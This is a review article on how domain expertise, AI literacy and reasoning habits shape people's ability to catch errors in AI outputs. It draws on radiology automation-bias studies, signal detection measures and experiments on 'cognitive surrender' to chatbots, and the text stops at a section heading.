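# Unequal Ability to Check AI Outputs: Expertise, Reasoning and Control in Human-AI Interaction

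## What does it take to check an AI's answer?

People who use artificial intelligence (AI) for advice, analysis or writing have to decide which of its outputs to accept. Scrutiny means judging whether an output is right and fit for its purpose before acting on it. People differ in how well they do this, partly because they differ in domain expertise (knowledge and practised skill in the subject of the task) and AI literacy (knowing how these systems work, where they fail and how to use them). Habits of reasoning and lack of time also contribute. Psychologists studied this problem in aviation long before chatbots existed, but it matters more now because lawmakers and employers rely on people to catch AI errors.

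The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) describes an AI-written summary, placed above Google's search results, that advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell, a director at the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK, called this "completely incorrect" and warned that following it could be dangerous, as Search Engine Journal reported. Google disputes the reporting and says that many of the newspaper's examples came from incomplete screenshots. Jewell can check the advice against what she knows about the disease. A newly diagnosed patient would lack that knowledge and would see only clearly worded advice that resembles what most people have heard about healthy eating.

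### What a checker needs

Knowledge of the subject is only part of the difference between the two readers. Checking an answer also takes an inclination to doubt it, a way to verify it, and time.

People can know more about a task without being more cautious in their judgments. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people in the UK to judge whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some participants saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but they did not require more evidence than others before answering yes. Seeing AI recommendations lowered the amount of evidence that participants required. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible to this shift as novices. That goes further than the data allow, since the participants were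 lay people and skill at word puzzles is very different from medical training. The finding that more knowledgeable participants were no more cautious is better supported.

Researchers can also measure the disposition to doubt. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) developed a 13-item questionnaire on it over six studies with 1,341 people. High scorers reported checking AI output more often and in more ways, and they judged more accurately whether a chatbot's claims were true. These findings are correlational, so they don't show whether teaching people to doubt would make them more accurate.

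A user who doubts an AI's answer needs a way to check it. The usual ways, according to Lau and colleagues, are to compare the output with an outside source, ask an expert, or look up the references the AI cites. A programmer can run a test. The patient in the example could phone a specialist nurse, which would settle the question without the patient knowing any oncology. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, that even a skilled overseer will struggle when the signs of an error are hidden, appear late or are scattered across several systems.

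Checking takes time. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who received only a recommendation spent an average of 28.9 seconds on each decision, while people who explored the evidence with no recommendation spent 48.5 seconds. Measuring AI-assisted work by its speed therefore discourages checking. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who are developing a commercial test of AI skills, leave speed out of their scores because a candidate who submits the AI's output unread always finishes first.

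Plenty of one ingredient does not make up for the lack of another. Illingworth, in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, retells the case of a 60-year-old who consulted ChatGPT and read that bromide can take the place of chloride. The man had studied nutrition at college. He ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months, which was ample time to check, and ended up in hospital for three weeks with hallucinations and a bromide level more than 200 times the top of the normal range. (Illingworth put the question to four chatbots in October 2026, and none of them repeated the mistake.)

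### Four outcomes

An AI's answer is right or wrong, and the person accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is right** | Correct advice used | Underreliance |
| **AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Error caught |

Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting output that is right. Both words describe behavior, so *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) counts it as overreliance when someone deeply suspicious of a chatbot still pastes its faulty code into a program. The human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley drew the same distinction in 1997, when they described the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation as opposite failures.

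Both failures occur in the same settings. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied quiz teams that could consult AI systems. The teams missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they were initially right. One of the strong teams leaned towards underreliance, and one of the weak teams leaned towards overreliance.

These outcomes are harder to count than to define, because when a person agrees with the AI, an observer cannot tell whether the person relied on it or reached the same view alone. Many experiments therefore ask for the person's own answer first, then show the AI's, and look only at the cases where the two conflict. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes this method and notes that it cannot measure reliance where the person and the AI already agreed. The method therefore leaves out the important case in which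 both make the same mistake.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite available evidence against it, is one cause of overreliance. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes an older definition, which describes people using the machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A radiologist shows automation bias when they sign off the AI's wrong reading without looking at the scan on their screen. The patient reading about dietary fat also overrelies, but the label fits less well because they have no contrary evidence to hand.

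Lawyers use the term more loosely. The European Union's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) equates automation bias with "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, and requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the bias has interacting technical, psychological and social causes, so awareness may not reduce it much.

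### Willingness to reject and ability to tell

A person who distrusts AI on principle and rejects every answer it gives will never accept an error, but will also gain nothing from the AI. A high rate of rejected errors is therefore poor evidence of skill unless we also know how many correct answers the person rejected.

The overall rate at which a person accepts an AI's answers is also a poor guide to how accurate their joint decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. Their joint decisions are 100% correct if the person rejects only wrong answers, but 33.3% correct if the person rejects only right ones.

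Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise, separates the two qualities. Let H be the share of correct advice that a person follows and F the share of wrong advice that the person follows. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into units of the standard normal curve. The first quantity, d′, is the ability to tell right advice from wrong. It is zero for someone who follows 70% of both kinds. The second, c, is the general leaning, positive for people who tend to reject advice and negative for people who tend to accept it.

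*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied this model to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks that ranged from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted a person's first answer, people switched 34% of the time if the AI was right (H = 0.34) and 20% of the time if it was wrong (F = 0.20). These rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people's resistance to wrong advice came more from a general reluctance to switch than from an ability to tell right advice from wrong. A person with that d′, shown one right and one wrong piece of advice, would favour the right one about 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

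How much a person should doubt an AI's answer depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious a mistake would be, so a doctor and a copywriter using the same AI should doubt it to different degrees. Peh and colleagues give the standard rule for when to overrule it. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, or four times as often as it is wrong, and that accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one. A person should then overrule the AI only if they notice something at least four times as likely to appear in a wrong answer as in a right one. If catching an error matters four times as much as keeping a right answer, they should overrule the AI if they notice something at least as likely to appear in a wrong answer as in a right one.

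### Catch rate, uptake rate and accuracy

For comparing people, two probabilities carry most of the information. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, label them q0 and q1. The catch rate, q0, is the probability that the person's final answer is right when the AI is wrong. The uptake rate, q1, is the probability that the person's final answer is right when the AI is right. If the AI is right with probability a, then

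accuracy = a·q1 + (1 − a)·q0.

To catch an error in this sense, a person must reject the AI's answer and also find the right one. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one.

Take an invented AI that is right 80% of the time and four invented people who answer yes-or-no questions with its help.

| Person | q1 | q0 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.95 | 0.60 | 88% |
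| Novice | 0.90 | 0.20 | 76% |
| Accepts everything | 1.00 | 0.00 | 80% |
| Rejects everything | 0.00 | 1.00 | 20% |

The expert's score is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.88, and the novice's is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.76. Of the 12 points between them, 8 come from catching errors (0.2 × 0.40) and 4 from using correct advice (0.8 × 0.05). Catching errors counts for less as the AI gets more accurate, because its weight, 1 − a, falls.

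The AI alone would score 80%, so the expert improves on its score and the novice lowers it. In 100 questions, the novice corrects 4 of the AI's 20 errors but changes 8 of its 80 right answers to wrong ones. The novice would score higher by accepting every answer, but would then catch no errors.

So an average score can look respectable even when someone catches very few of the AI's errors. Two people with the same score can also differ in how many errors they catch. Someone who never changes a right answer to a wrong one and catches 40% of errors scores 88%, just like the expert, but lets through 12 AI errors in 100 questions, while the expert lets through 8. If the AI's errors are the dangerous ones, as with a missed tumour or an unsafe command, the expert is the better checker.

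Shi and colleagues found this pattern in real judgements. They collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions on topics such as factual claims, deceptive AI behaviour and unsafe plans, and took the most common answer among three raters. Unaided, the raters were right on 62.5% of the questions. Raters who saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model, each with a short rationale, were right on 61.7%. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, the raters' accuracy (the catch rate) fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, while on the questions that it got right their accuracy rose by 7.3 points. Because Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the questions, these changes lowered overall accuracy by about 5.6 points and raised it by about 4.8. A second form of help, in which Google's Gemini split each task into parts and filled in most of the answers, raised overall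 accuracy to 64.5% but cut the catch rate by a similar amount. The aided and unaided answers came from separate studies with no record of random assignment, so some of the difference may reflect who took part.

The formula is limited because it treats every mistake as equally serious. It also treats a as a property of the AI, although a person who asks better questions may get better answers and so have a higher a. Both q0 and q1 can vary with the task, the interface and the time available, so neither is a fixed trait.

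### Keeping control

Control matters as well as accuracy. The person in the table who accepts every AI answer gets 80% of the questions right but makes none of the decisions. Keeping control of a decision means setting the goal, being able to overrule the AI, and understanding the result well enough to take responsibility for it.

The last two conditions closely resemble ones in the research on oversight. Sterz and colleagues argue that an effective overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control and fitting intentions, and that the first three together are enough to make the person morally responsible. Their overseer supervises a system whose purpose somebody else has chosen. The goal is included here because a person using a chatbot usually chooses the purpose too, and can lose sight of it by drifting towards whatever the AI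 offers.

A person who checks an AI's output must be able to overrule it in practice. The European Commission's text of Article 14 lists the powers to disregard, override or reverse an output and to stop the system. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that routinely ignores the overseer's objections. These leave the overseer with the blame but no way to prevent harm. People appear to notice when they lack a real choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on drone oversight in which participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than participants who had one.

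It is harder to specify how much understanding a person needs to answer for a result. Sterz and colleagues ask only for enough to achieve the purpose of the oversight. A stricter standard would rule out most of ordinary life, which relies on epistemic dependence, or believing something on another's authority without being able to check the reasons for it. A manager who signs off an AI-written sales forecast should be able to say what it assumes, what would show it to be wrong, and why it was good enough to act on, but need not be able to rebuild the model behind it.

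## Do domain experts catch more AI errors?

Domain experts usually catch more AI errors, although even very experienced doctors miss many. Most of the evidence comes from medical imaging, where hospitals record how long a doctor has trained and practised, and researchers can decide in advance which of an AI's suggestions will be wrong. The studies mostly use years of experience as a proxy for domain expertise, which helps explain why their results sometimes disagree.

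### Planted errors in breast and brain scans

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they presented as an AI system. For each image, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for rating how suspicious a breast image looks. The category guides what happens to the patient next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

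| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The columns give each group's uptake rate and catch rate. The uptake rates differ by less than three points, but the very experienced readers' catch rate is more than double that of the inexperienced readers. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on cases the AI gets right would therefore see almost no difference between these two groups. According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the very experienced readers averaged over 15 years of experience but still got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong.

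Only five of the 27 radiologists were in the very experienced group. Every reading also came with a suggestion, so the study can't show how many of the 12 images these radiologists would have rated correctly without one. Some of the low scores may be due to the images being hard to rate.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery wall that can burst, on 20 brain scans. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once without AI and once with a commercial AI program. The program had made real errors on ten of the scans, marking a harmless feature, such as a loop in a normal artery, as an aneurysm.

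Without AI, the three inexperienced radiologists rated 19 of 30 features that were not aneurysms as certainly harmless, the same number as the three very experienced ones. When the AI marked the same features as aneurysms, the inexperienced readers' count fell to 7, while the very experienced readers' count stayed at 19. The moderately experienced readers' count fell from 18 to 14, a change that could be chance. The false alarms also led the inexperienced readers to recommend a follow-up scan for 21 of the 30 features instead of 9. Each group had only three readers, but the comparison is unusually well controlled because each reader judged the same features with and without the false alarm.

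*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), from Ankara University, reports the most recent of these experiments. The researchers gave 15 invented breast-imaging cases to 20 radiology residents, doctors training in the specialty. ChatGPT wrote the cases and two radiologists checked them. Each case described a patient and their scan findings, and ended with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. The researchers made two versions of each case, one with a sound estimate and one with an estimate that was off by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of each case.

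Ten residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. The researchers counted how often residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy or a routine check a year later.

| Residents | Right next step, sound estimate | Right next step, wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | 77.3% | 45.3% |
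| Advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The early-stage residents' worst fall came on the cancer cases, where a falsely low estimate cut their accuracy from 92% to 48%. The advanced residents chose correctly in 96% of the same cases. (Each of these figures rests on 25 answers.)

The two breast-imaging studies probably differ because of their tasks, not because doctors still in training are much better at catching errors than radiologists with 15 years' practice. The Ankara residents read a written description of findings that someone else had already identified. An advanced resident who reads about a spiky, irregular mass can see that a cancer risk of 20% contradicts it, but a radiologist looking at a mammogram has to find the mass first. The Ankara result therefore shows how expertise can help once the relevant evidence has been described, and the mammography result is a better guide to reading images.

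### Why expertise helps

Experts can form their own view of a case, and wrong AI advice then conflicts with it. Novices without a firm view don't encounter this conflict.

The Ankara residents' confidence ratings fit this explanation. After each case, they rated their confidence in the AI's estimate from 1 to 5. Advanced residents' median rating was 5 for sound estimates and 1 for wrong ones, while early-stage residents' medians were 4 and 3. The form didn't mark any estimates as wrong, so the advanced residents must have been comparing them with their own reading of the findings. The early-stage residents had some sense that the wrong estimates were less trustworthy, but a doctor with only a vague doubt still doesn't know what to do instead.

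People can judge a case correctly and still act on the AI's error. When radiology residents in Ankara saw a wrong AI estimate but put the case in the right BI-RADS category, they still followed the estimate to the wrong next step 19.4% of the time. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues interpret this as residents handing responsibility for the decision to the AI, but that is a guess because they did not record the residents' reasoning.

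AI can also replace a novice's judgement without changing their answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents first read mammograms alone and then saw an AI's assessment. When they changed only how confident they were, their main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, so they had become surer of a diagnosis without finding anything new in the image.

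The same advice should move a novice more than an expert. Suppose an AI is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, a novice on 60% and an expert on 90%, and that their errors are independent. When the novice and the AI disagree, either the AI is right and the novice wrong (0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32) or the reverse (0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12). The AI is almost three times as likely to be right, so a novice who acts on these odds always defers to it. When the expert and the AI disagree, the probabilities are 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 that the AI is right and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 that the expert is. The expert is more than twice as likely to be right, and so never defers if acting on these odds.

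| | Alone | When the AI is right | When the AI is wrong | Overall with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who defers | 60% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Expert who does not | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Right advice raises the novice's accuracy by 40 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 60, while neither changes the expert's. Overall, deferring raises the novice's accuracy from 60% to 80%. Deferring is the most accurate policy for someone who cannot tell good advice from bad, so a novice who catches no errors may not be lazy or gullible. Real people fall between these extremes because they feel surer about some cases than others.

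The calculations treat the person's mistakes and the AI's as unrelated. If the AI tends to fail on cases that people also find hard, experts will be less able to judge the outputs that most need checking.

### Do benefit and risk fall on the same people?

The arithmetic predicts that the people AI helps most are also the people it can mislead most. The aneurysm study fits that prediction well. The inexperienced radiologists found 69% of the aneurysms without AI and all of them with it. Their specificity, the share of patients without an aneurysm whom they correctly cleared, fell from 81% to 66% with AI, although the study was so small that this drop could be due to chance. The very experienced readers changed little, finding 94% of the aneurysms without AI and 97% with it.

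Two reviews support the part of the prediction about benefit. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* concludes that less experienced readers generally gain most from AI, which narrows the gap between them and experts but doesn't close it. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found the same pattern in several studies, but many of the experience groups it compared had only one reader.

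Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) write in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* that "gain and risk concentrate in the same group". They base this on other people's studies, including the mammography experiment, but their own results show that specialists can gain a lot too. They asked 231 emergency doctors in Türkiye to look for pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, on 20 chest X-rays, first alone and then with an AI's marks. On the five X-rays where the condition was present but hard to see, specialists working alone spotted it 62.6% of the time. After the AI's alert, the researchers counted 92.1% of these cases as caught. General practitioners went from 49.9% to 79.7%, so both groups gained about 30 percentage points.

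The study probably overstates those gains. A case counted as caught if the doctor spotted the condition at first or ordered a CT scan after the alert, so the score could rise but never fall. About 30% of the paired answers also contradicted each other, partly because the form gave doctors no clear way to say that the AI had prompted a scan. Leaving those answers out roughly halves the rise in CT orders on the subtle cases. Every AI output in the study was correct, so the study cannot show whether specialists would have caught an error. It does show that AI can still help experienced doctors when a finding is hard to see.

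Testing both halves of the prediction requires each person's answer without AI, and separate results for right and wrong advice. Three more studies provide them:

- Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 photographs of children's eardrums to 259 Swedish doctors and medical students, then repeated them with invented AI suggestions, 3 of which were wrong.
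- Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, gave X-rays of arms and hands to 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. The AI was real, and it was wrong on 9 of the 21 examinations.
- Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, studied 22 endoscopists, doctors who examine the digestive tract with a camera. They watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, and judged whether it had begun to do so.

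The table gives accuracy first without AI, then with it. The percentages for Barrett's oesophagus come from adding up the decisions that Roser and colleagues list.

| Task | Group | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eardrums | Medical students | 69% → 83% | 35% → 17% |
| Eardrums | Doctors with 11 or more years | 71% → 87% | 56% → 36% |
| Arm and hand X-rays | Students | 44% → 57% | 59% → 49% |
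| Arm and hand X-rays | Qualified radiographers | 51% → 65% | 69% → 64% |
| Barrett's oesophagus | Non-experts | 71% → 81% | 46% → 37% |
| Barrett's oesophagus | Experts | 76% → 81% | 43% → 33% |

None of the three studies shows the full pattern. In the eardrum study, experienced doctors caught AI errors at about twice the students' rate, but they had started well ahead, and wrong advice lowered both groups' scores by around 20 points. The doctors' advantage came from greater skill at reading eardrums, and there was no sign that they resisted bad advice better. Wrong advice lowered student radiographers' scores by 9.6 points and qualified radiographers' by 4.3. The students also changed their minds more often, but right advice helped both groups about equally. In the Barrett's study, right advice helped non-experts twice as much as experts, and wrong advice hurt both groups equally.

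These groups differed less in skill than their titles suggest. Working alone, the medical students identified 64% of the eardrums and the most experienced doctors 69%. The Barrett's experts were right 71% of the time and the non-experts 68%. If expertise protects people by improving their own judgement, it can't protect them much when their judgement is only slightly better. By contrast, the inexperienced aneurysm readers missed nearly a third of the aneurysms when reading alone, while the specialists missed 6%. That study also shows the clearest difference in how people responded to AI.

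The largest of the radiologist studies, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), analysed how AI changed the accuracy of 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. Some improved and some got worse, and neither years of experience, nor a specialism in chest imaging, nor familiarity with AI tools predicted who would benefit.

The radiologists' unaided skill did not predict how much they improved with AI either, when Yu and colleagues measured skill and improvement on different sets of cases. Measuring both on the same cases makes weak readers seem to benefit most, because a radiologist who does badly through bad luck will probably do better on the next attempt, with or without AI. When the researchers deliberately made this mistake, a strong relationship appeared. Studies that sort people by their scores can make the same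 mistake, but those that sort them by years of training avoid it.

This result weakens the claim that AI helps novices most, but it does not refute the prediction about benefit and risk. Yu and colleagues averaged each radiologist's results over correct and incorrect AI predictions, so a radiologist who gained a lot from the correct ones and lost a lot from the incorrect ones could have the same average as one who ignored the AI. The participants were also all radiologists, so their expertise varied much less than it would in a group ranging from students to specialists.

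### How experts go wrong

Experts can reject good advice as well as bad. In the Barrett's study, experts were more likely than non-experts to change a right answer to a wrong one even though the AI was also right. Roser and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it performs well. But the finding rests on 5 decisions by experts and 6 by non-experts, and aversion is a strange explanation because the experts abandoned an answer that matched the AI's. They may have changed their minds when they saw the video again.

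Experts who kept a wrong initial answer after the AI gave the right one would be better evidence of aversion. Experts did so in 41 of 57 cases (72%) and non-experts in 113 of 183 (62%), a gap that could easily be chance. In later interviews, doctors often could not explain why they had disregarded the AI, beyond saying that it "did not feel right". An expert's intuition often draws on real knowledge that is hard to put into words, but in these cases it was wrong.

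In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a small experiment on diagnosing autism from written records. Fully trained clinicians were right in 56% of cases when their AI tool was right and 67% when it was wrong. For trainees, the figures were 69% and 0%. Only ten decisions involved wrong advice, four of them by trainees, so the 67% and 0% mean little, but the trainees' result is consistent with the Ankara results.

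The Barrett's study also shows that AI and people find the same cases hard. Experts working alone were right 76% of the time on videos that the AI judged correctly, but only 43% of the time on videos it got wrong. Their own judgement was therefore less reliable on the videos where the AI needed correcting, which helps to explain why they caught no more errors than the non-experts. Studies with invented errors can hide this problem, because a researcher can attach a wrong suggestion to an easy case.

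Whether experts catch an AI error also depends on the kind of error. When an AI wrongly marks a spot on a scan, an expert can look at that spot and dismiss it. When the AI fails to mark a cancer, nothing on the screen prompts the expert to look again. The AuntMinnie radiology news article *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 experiment in which Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham tracked the eyes of ten professional mammogram readers. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, and they looked at the images slightly less intently. On healthy cases where the AI raised a false alarm, their specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it.

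The specialists in the aneurysm study seemed immune to AI errors, but Kim and colleagues tested readers only on false alarms, not on aneurysms that the AI missed. Many of the readers assumed that a commercial product would rarely miss an aneurysm, and that assumption would make a miss hard to catch.

### Error rates in the laboratory and the clinic

In the main part of the mammography experiment, 30% of the AI's suggestions were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that this is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, that the AI was simulated, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The rates at which readers caught wrong suggestions and accepted correct ones put very experienced readers about 9.5 percentage points ahead of inexperienced ones in overall accuracy. If those rates stayed the same but the AI was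 wrong only 5% of the time, the lead would shrink to about 4 points.

People who see an AI error once a month may catch a smaller share of errors than these experiments suggest, because frequent errors may put people on their guard. The AI in the radiography study was wrong nearly half the time, and participants' average trust in it fell from about 4 out of 5 to just over 3 during a short survey.

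A high rate of false alarms is realistic for rare conditions. Kim and colleagues estimate that if 2% of patients have an aneurysm, only one in nine patients flagged by a typical detection program will have one. Beginners who trust such alarms could send many healthy people for further scans.

Working conditions can also stop experts from acting on what they know. Some of the more experienced aneurysm readers said that in practice they might recommend a follow-up scan for a finding the AI had flagged, even if they thought an aneurysm unlikely, to avoid legal trouble.

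### Years of experience and skill

None of these studies can fully separate expertise from other differences between the groups. The inexperienced aneurysm readers were all women aged 26 to 30, and the very experienced ones were all men aged 36 to 50, so age or sex could in principle account for some of the difference. In Ankara, every advanced resident had both more years of training and a completed breast-imaging rotation, and either could have produced the result. Doctors who find that they read scans poorly may also leave the specialty, so veterans may be better partly because weaker readers have left.

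If a few months of focused practice provide most of the protection against AI errors, a hospital could give every resident that practice before they use AI. If the protection takes 15 years to build, or depends on who stays in the job, the hospital would need a senior doctor to check juniors' AI-assisted work. General knowledge of AI seems a poor substitute, since Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training. Experience also won't protect doctors permanently if routine use of AI weakens the skill behind it. Testing the same residents with planted errors shortly before and after a breast-imaging rotation would show how much the rotation itself contributes.

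## Which reasoning habits protect people who are not experts?

Most chatbot users have no special training in the subject they ask about, so whether they catch errors depends on how they think and how readily they trust the chatbot. Experiments with puzzles and trivia, which need little specialist knowledge, suggest that people adopt fewer wrong answers if they trust AI less or have a high need for cognition, a measure of how much someone seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. Need for cognition has a modest effect, and finding out that the AI has been wrong helps more, but outside a laboratory people often don't find out.

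### Cognitive surrender

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people. Each participant tried to solve seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. Most participants could consult ChatGPT in a chat window beside the puzzle and were free to ignore its answers. Hidden instructions, which varied at random from puzzle to puzzle, made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

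The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. Those without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with AI solved 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. These figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which people never opened the chat. When people did consult the chatbot, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

In terms of the signal-detection measures introduced earlier, these rates give a d′ of about 0.6, so people had some ability to tell right advice from wrong, and a c of about −1.1, so they leaned strongly towards accepting it. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, d′ was similar but people leaned towards rejecting advice. The leaning probably differs because those participants had already committed to an answer before the AI contradicted them, while Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the chatbot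 before thinking about the puzzle.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour cognitive surrender: adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the whole, as when an accountant uses a calculator. Many psychologists divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave propose AI as a System 3, whose answers can replace both.

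A puzzle in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how people can miss a wrong answer. A sourdough starter doubles in size every day. On which day was it half its day 10 size? The answer is day 9, but many people think of day 5, because 5 is half of 10. If a chatbot also answers day 5 and explains that half the time gives half the growth, it agrees with the reader's first thought, so nothing prompts the reader to check the answer.

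Testing the answer exposes the mistake. If the starter were half its final size on day 5, it would reach full size on day 6, four days too early. The right answer is day 9. On day 5 the starter is only 1/32 of its final size, with five doublings to go. This check takes a few seconds and no knowledge of baking, but the reader has to want to do it.

Because the chatbot's wrong answers were the tempting ones, the 80% figure overstates the harm it did. Many people would have fallen for the same answers without it. Consider 100 puzzles on which people consulted a faulty chatbot. They followed it on about 80, so they were right on 20 at most. If they would have solved 46 alone, like the comparison group, the chatbot cost them at least 26 right answers, and most of the other wrong answers would have been wrong anyway. (The cost was smaller if the people who opened the chat were weaker at puzzles.)

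Shaw and Nave also recorded people's answers but not their reasoning. They therefore count both someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing and someone who copied the answer without reading it as having surrendered.

### Trust, need for cognition and fluid intelligence

After the puzzles, participants answered questionnaires on their trust in AI and their need for cognition. They also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Shaw and Nave pooled the three experiments and estimated how much difference each trait made.

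The table gives two measures. The first is the gap between a person's accuracy when the chatbot's advice was right and when it was wrong. For the average participant, the odds of a right answer were about 16 times higher when the chatbot was right. The second measure covers only cases where people had consulted a chatbot that was wrong, and compares the odds that they adopted its answer with the odds that they corrected it.

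| One standard deviation more of | Gap between right and wrong advice | Odds of adopting a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | × 2.81 | × 4.36 |
| Need for cognition | × 0.83 | × 0.46 |
| Fluid intelligence | × 0.69 | × 0.37 |

Among people who either adopted or corrected a wrong answer, about 79% adopted it. Applying the odds in the table to that average gives adoption rates of about 94% for someone with high trust, 63% for someone with a high need for cognition and 58% for someone with high fluid intelligence. These conversions are rough and probably exaggerate the differences, because the statistical model estimates odds for individuals, not for the whole sample.

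Need for cognition looks less protective on the first measure. Multiplying the average gap of 16 by 0.83 leaves about 13, so people who enjoy thinking still did far worse when the chatbot was wrong. The two measures differ partly because the second depends on skill at puzzles, since people count as having corrected the chatbot only if they find the right answer. The gap is a better measure of reliance because someone who never opened the chat would show no gap, however good they were at puzzles.

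The two separate experiments suggest that need for cognition protects people partly because those who score higher on it use the chatbot less. In the first, these people opened the chat less often and did better on the puzzles where the chatbot was wrong. Once they had opened the chat, though, they were not reliably less likely to follow a wrong answer. In the second, neither need for cognition nor fluid intelligence predicted whether people followed the chatbot's advice, but trust predicted this in both experiments.

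Whether avoiding a chatbot helps depends on how often the chatbot is right. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people without time pressure who used the chatbot at most once solved 51.5% of the puzzles. Those who used it more solved 80.0% when it was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, or about 50% overall if it is right half the time. If it were right 80% of the time and these rates stayed the same, they would solve 68%. Avoiding the AI is therefore a poor substitute for checking its answers when it is usually right.

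### Time pressure, payment and feedback

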